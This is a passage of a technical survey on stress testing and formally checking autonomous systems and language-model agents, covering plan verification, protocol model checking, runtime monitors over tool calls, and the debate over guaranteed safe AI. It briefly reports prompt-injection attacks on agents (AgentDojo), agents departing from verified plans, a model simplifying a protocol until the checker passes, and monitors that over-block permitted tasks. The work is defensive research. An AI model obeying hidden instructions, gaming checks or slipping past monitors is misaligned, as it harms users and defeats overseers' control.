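Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that fail, the most likely one gets the highest total. For example, three disturbances with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and a total of −6.9. One disturbance with probability 0.01 and two with probability 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.0025 and a higher total of −6.0. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely collision still gets a higher total than a likely near miss.

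Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa, which is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. The prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state the learner could neither read nor restore, so it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the learner could return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and spends most of its runs on the branches that have scored well.

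In the simulator, pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three, and otherwise flew according to a statistical model based on radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the learner chose how the pilots flew, so the result doesn't mean that 18 per cent of encounters are dangerous.

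In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages about which should climb, and all three received the same climb rate, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also occurs in the older system, TCAS.

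The researchers also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner for making only one of them fail. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS Xa failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS Xa had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which an aviation standards body accepted in 2018.

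Which failure is "most likely" depends on the model of the disturbances. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first advisory, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are probably even rarer than the model predicts. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning used less computation than tree search and found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search.

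### Learning from agents that fail more often

Without a miss distance or a robustness score, the only result of each run is whether it failed. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, almost every run gives the same result. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using data from earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, which fail much more often. They trained a network on this data to predict, from the initial conditions and the stage of training, whether a run would fail. To test the final agent, they drew many initial conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

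They tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom, which failed if it fell. One baseline drew initial conditions at random. The other replayed those that had caused failures during training, most recent first. With five agents for each task, the median number of runs needed to find a failure was:

| Task | Predictor | Random | Replay |
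|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 | 1,000 | no useful cases to replay |
| Humanoid | 33 | 110,000 | 10,000 |

On the humanoid, random testing needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one failure, more than the agent had needed for its training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes for training. Replay found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle every case that had once made it fall but could still fall in others.

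The predictor depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions. If training removes all the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

More recent falsification tools also use a fast learned predictor to decide which slow simulation to run next, but most model the system itself and don't need its training history. At least four of the seven tools in the 2025 falsification competition learned such a model. For example, FReaK fits a linear model to the simulations it has run so far, calculates the input with the lowest predicted score, and tries that input in the real simulator.

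### What current tools find and miss

The competition, part of ARCH-COMP, has run every year since 2017, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition. In 2025, each tool had ten attempts at every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared those results with a new approach, in which a language model proposes the inputs. Its prompt contains the formula, the signal names and the results of the last ten simulations. To save money, they allowed this approach only 100 simulations per attempt.

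On 14 of 21 requirements, OpenAI's language model gpt-5-mini did at least as well as the best competition tool. On six, it found a violation with its first simulation in every attempt. For the speed requirement, an open-source model's output included the explanation that a violation needed full throttle and no braking. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average without the formula and signal names and 1.4 with them. But on one neural-network requirement, NNx, it found a violation with its first simulation even without any names, probably by trying a simple choice, such as the ends of the allowed ranges, that happened to work.

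The failures are just as informative. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those attempts in brackets:

| Requirement | FReaK | Language model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (AT1) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Car's gear changes (AT51) | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 1 (923) |
| Car's gear changes (AT54) | 10 (2.4) | 0 | 3 (932) |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) | 10 (38.6) |
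| Fighter jet's ground avoidance (F16) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser (SC) | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

On the speed requirement, ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each found no violation, although pressing the accelerator is enough to cause one. The language model missed the gear violations, where the score is flat. It also did worse than random sampling on the neural-network controller, even though it was allowed 100 simulations and random sampling needed only 38.6 on average.

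A search that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried did not cause a violation in that simulator. It doesn't rule out violations, or even show that they are rare, because the search chose its inputs deliberately instead of sampling them from the conditions the system will meet. An empty result is somewhat more reassuring if the same search is known to find violations of similar requirements. An engineer can test this by planting a fault in the system and checking that the search finds it.

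### Bounding the probability of failure

Random runs are inefficient for finding failures, but they can put an upper bound on the probability of failure. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs do pass, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5 per cent. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

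| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

The last row matches an example from Uesato and colleagues, in which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each mile counts as an independent run, a manufacturer would need about 300 million accident-free miles. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the manufacturer would need about 470 million miles in total. If the engineers change the policy after a failure, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different policy.

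A system with a low bound on its failure probability can still fail. For example, 1.5 million ACAS Xu simulations without a collision give a bound of 2 in a million, although the backward search found collisions. The bound also applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled, so three million clean runs in dry weather give no bound for rain.

### Importance sampling

For a small system with known probabilities, a model checker can compute the failure probability exactly. For larger systems, importance sampling can reduce the number of simulation runs needed to estimate it. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than they really are, then corrects the estimate by weighting each failing run by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

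Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in one flight in 1,000, crashes in half of those flights, and never crashes otherwise. The crash probability is 0.0005, so random testing needs 2,000 flights on average to see one crash. If the engineer puts a gust in half of the test flights, 1,000 flights produce about 250 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the gust's real probability divided by its probability in the tests, 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005.

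Suppose the drone's sensor also fails in one flight in 1,000, never together with a gust, and that this always causes a crash. The true crash probability is then 0.0015. If the engineer doesn't know this and the test includes a sensor failure in only one flight in 100,000, about 99 per cent of batches of 1,000 flights will contain none. These batches give estimates near 0.0005, a third of the true value, and the estimates look reliable because they are close to one another. In the remaining batches, a single sensor failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The method is correct on average, but almost every estimate is too low. If the test never includes sensor failures, the average is too low as well.

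Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose the test conditions, a form of importance sampling. To estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those results could not be used to choose between them. The version chosen by importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

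They acknowledge that the method will often underestimate the risk if the predictor misses a kind of failure. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure, which offers some protection. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they include at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation, but it can't detect a missed kind of failure that is too rare to appear in the random tests. The only check on the estimate is then the 3/n bound from the random runs.

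## Checking agents built on language models

A language-model agent is also a policy. It receives a request in ordinary language, such as "cancel my flight and refund me", and carries it out by calling tools, which are programs that look up a booking, send a message or move money. Its state is the conversation so far, the data the tools can read or change, and any running totals, such as the number of refunds issued. An action is a tool call with its arguments, and a trace is the record of the calls and their results.

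Each step of the classical method is hard to apply to agents built on language models. Running the policy on every reachable state, as COOL-MC does, isn't practical, because conversations have no fixed length and language models are slow to query. The inputs can be any text that a user types or a web page contains, so they can't be specified as ranges of numbers. The requirements usually come as a policy document written for human staff.

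Researchers therefore check something smaller than the whole agent, such as a plan before the agent carries it out, the protocol several agents use to coordinate, or the trace of tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods. The check comes before the agent acts in 15 of them, while it acts in 8 and afterwards in 6. The other 9 have no defined time for the check. Checking beforehand can prevent harm but requires a complete plan. Checking each call works without a plan but can't account for calls the agent hasn't proposed yet.

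### Checking a plan before any tool runs

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes its plan as a small transition system, with conditions that decide which step comes next. Each tool has a contract that states what its inputs must satisfy and what its outputs will satisfy. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules for any tool results the contracts allow.

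Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if at most 24 have passed, and otherwise refuses. The airline also forbids cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. The plan never checks for this, so the verifier rejects it and returns the rule that the plan could break to the language model. The model can revise the plan up to eight times before the plan runs on the real reservation.

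The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan for another way forward. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule was:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best of four other methods | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
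| Retail | 114 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 43 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA had no violations with any of the four language models tested, but its monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The improvement in completed tasks is therefore better evidence than the lack of violations, although on Toolathlon the unguarded agent finished 30.2 per cent of tasks if we ignore the rules it broke.

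The monitor prevented more violations than the proofs did. On the airline tasks with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations and verified plans to 10. There were 12 violations after a library of ready-made sub-plans was added, and none after the monitor was added as well. The monitor also raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50 to 60 per cent.

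### Model-checking how agents coordinate

Several agents working at once can block each other, just as two processes do when each raises its flag and waits for the other. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, look for such faults before the agents start. Their system, presented in May 2026, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels through which agents may send each other messages.
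2. It writes each agent's part of the protocol in PlusCal, a notation that resembles a programming language and translates into TLA+.
3. The model checker TLC searches for a violation.
4. If TLC finds one, the language model uses the violating trace to repair the protocol, and TLC checks it again.
5. Once TLC finds no violation, each agent receives its part of the protocol in its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list from step 1 doesn't allow.

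The protocol model represents a language model's decisions as nondeterministic choices, as the lift model did for its passengers, so there is no need to predict what an agent will decide. If a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for changes, the protocol model contains both branches and TLC explores both.

TLC checks that the agents never deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that all locks have been released and all messages read at the end. By default it allows at most three waiting messages per channel. It doesn't check the quality of the work. It also doesn't check any liveness property, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting drafts.

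The researchers wrote 48 tasks, such as building software or running a laboratory, and had Claude Opus 4.6 design the protocols. It got 30 (62.5 per cent) right on the first attempt and needed at most four repairs for each of the rest. Only 4 of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt. The largest model checked had 7.7 million states, and every check finished within a minute.

Twenty of the 29 failed checks were deadlocks. In a typical one, a coordinating agent stops after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent's tool call then fails, so it sends its message again, and no agent is left to receive it. The nine tasks that involved only locks caused no trouble, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known way to prevent deadlock.

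Xia and colleagues then ran the agents in simulated environments, 3,456 times in all. With gpt-5-mini, each arrangement had 432 runs:

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Same prompts, without the protocol monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
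| A chat room and no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so many runs stopped with work unfinished.

Because these arrangements differ in more than verification, a better test of the model checking compares verified and unverified protocols for the same 15 tasks under the same monitor. Across 270 runs, verification reduced the share that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1 to 14.1 per cent.

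It didn't reduce the share to zero because the proof covers the protocol, and an agent may take the protocol's steps in a different order. The monitor checks only whether a message or lock request is allowed at all. A verified protocol can also depart from the task. When TLC ran out of time, the language model sometimes simplified the protocol until the check could finish, which can remove behaviour the task needed.

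### Temporal rules over tool calls

A rule about a trace needs no model of the agent. "No cancellation before the reservation is read" is ¬cancel W read, the same form as the earlier rule about access and authentication. Its monitor works the same way, with the states "unread", "read" and "error". Suppose an agent proposes these calls:

| Proposed call | Monitor before | Decision | Monitor after |
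|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer | unread | allow | unread |
| Cancel reservation | unread | block | unread |
| Read reservation | unread | allow | read |
| Cancel reservation | read | allow | read |

The blocked call never runs, so it doesn't become part of the trace. The agent learns which rule the call would have broken, reads the reservation and tries again. If the company only checked its logs afterwards, the monitor would enter "error" at the second call of "look up, cancel, read", and the later read couldn't undo the error.

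An agent satisfies this rule even if it reads one reservation and cancels another, or if its attempt to read the reservation returns an error. The airline presumably wants the agent to read each reservation successfully before canceling it. SOTERIA's formulas can express this requirement because they compare the arguments and results of different calls.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles such rules into finite automata. The atomic propositions are simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument equals a stored value, or whether a count has passed a limit. The checking doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

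Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, the contract may assume that the authorisation service supplies valid limits and require the agent to keep refunds within them. A report can then show whether the agent broke a rule or the service failed. The automata use LTL on finite traces, so they can also check that a confirmation follows every refund, a rule that no single call violates. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation when the session is about to end, and records a failure if none follows.

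The main live test was SOPBench, which has customer-service procedures from seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks ask for things that the procedure permits and others for things it forbids. With gemini-2.5-flash as the agent, the results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
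| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting worked worst for long procedures. When a task had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18 per cent of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed them all. With a weaker language model, prompting blocked 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98 per cent.

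However, the same contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe traces in recorded runs of 23 language models. The researchers attribute most of the rest to missing rules, a problem that a faster or more exact checker wouldn't fix.

The other three benchmarks used recorded traces:

- AgentDojo tests agents against hostile instructions hidden in the text they read. ContrAgent's rules would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent across 22 language models. The replay stops at the first blocked call, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done next.
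- R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. ContrAgent found 87 per cent of the unsafe ones, and 97 per cent of its warnings were correct.
- τ²-bench normally scores only whether a customer-service task ends with the right data. Claude 3.7 achieved this on all four attempts for 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the field, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule.

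The last result depends heavily on one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Almost all of Claude's successful traces broke it. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rises from zero to between 19 and 59 per cent. A company that cares mainly about wrongful refunds would draw different conclusions from the results with and without the rule.

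ContrAgent covers only behavior visible in the tool calls, so harmful content in a reply needs a separate check. Two of its three developers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

### Turning policies into formulas

In both SOTERIA and ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formulas and people review them. SOTERIA's researchers spent a few hours on each benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language, so a reviewer who doesn't read temporal logic can compare it with the policy.

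This review matters because a formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. "Passengers may cancel within 24 hours" could refer to the time since booking or the time until departure, and a checker will accept a formula for either reading. Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which language models translate descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases but preserved the intended meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best model with extra training for the task preserved it in 34.2 per cent.

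These numbers may not apply to current systems, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, or to writing temporal rules, which is a different task from describing a planning problem. For temporal logic, several studies report that over 90 per cent of generated formulas are well formed, but Dantas and colleagues found no study in which fewer than 10 per cent had the wrong meaning on open-ended tasks. A proof based on a wrong formula is arguably worse than no proof, because people may stop looking for the fault.

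### Blocking actions and completing tasks

Even a correct rule may leave an agent unable to finish its work. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two open-weight language models on airline and retail tasks, with a monitor meant to block unsafe actions. The monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of these actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. It also made conversations longer and required more computation.

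Methods that offer the agent an alternative seem to do better than just blocking a call, which doesn't show the agent how to reach the goal safely. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one as the language model writes it. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. SOTERIA's plans serve a similar purpose. Neither result directly contradicts Sah and Sah, since the language models and tasks differ, but together they suggest that the low completion rate isn't inevitable.

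Another option is to warn before a violation becomes likely. ProbGuard, also in the review, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs to estimate the risk of a violation. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, while the agent still completed 80.4 per cent of its tasks. The learned chain partly replaces the missing transition model, but it may be wrong about situations that the recorded runs didn't contain.

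Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", the lowest of four ratings, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven claims include the PDDL translation figures, the result from Sah and Sah, and ProbGuard's early warnings. Most rest on a single study in a narrow setting, and nobody has independently replicated the 94 and 5 per cent figures.

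The review also has gaps. One person chose the studies, and when the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38. They also found ten older studies that the original search had missed and that all three reviewers judged eligible.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Airline agents have a few dozen tools and a written policy. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

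- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

SOTERIA has all three on a small scale, with its tool contracts as the world model, the airline's rules as the specification, and Dafny as the verifier. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone could write a world model and a specification for a system that acts in the physical world.

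Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world, because they work on systems whose rules are fully specified, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the required model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work.

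Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe AI, replied in the comments under Dickson's post. He thinks known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He also argues that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design systems to be verifiable. This second argument is stronger, because engineers already change a lock or shrink a neural network to make a proof possible. Knowing the fundamental laws of physics helps less, because they don't provide a model small enough to check or the data about starting conditions that Dickson asks for.

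Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. The world model only needs enough detail for the specification, and where feasible it should be an over-approximation. Their definition also allows guarantees weaker than a proof of absolute safety. Such a model seems possible for a machine in a fenced-off cell, since engineers can assume the worst about anything they can't predict.

That approach is much harder to apply to people. A commenter on a published reply to the critics asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allowed every reaction a person might have would probably include a harmful reaction to almost any message, so the verifier would reject nearly everything the system could say. Narrowing the model would let more messages pass, but the guarantee would depend on a theory of how people behave.

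Specifying what to prove is a separate problem. Another commenter on Dickson's post accepts that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, for example that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but doubts that it could carry a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. That proof would need a description of every system the program might affect, including undiscovered faults. The objection applies even to software, where the rules are exact.

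In response to such doubts, Omohundro described a narrower aim: to protect infrastructure, such as cryptographic keys and the hardware that AI runs on, and to have trusted programs check the proofs that an untrusted AI supplies with its designs. A small checker can already verify such proofs for circuits and Lean theorems. His critics found this aim more plausible, but pointed out that a dangerous system could also act outside the protected infrastructure.

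Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the broader proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. Within a year of the 2024 paper, one of the proposal's defenders agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, and said that projects funded by ARIA and others would test it. As of 2026, the published results for language-model agents still concern bookings, shop orders and similar tasks. Dantas and colleagues found no system that guarantees the safety of an agent's plans over a whole task, even in settings far simpler than the physical world.
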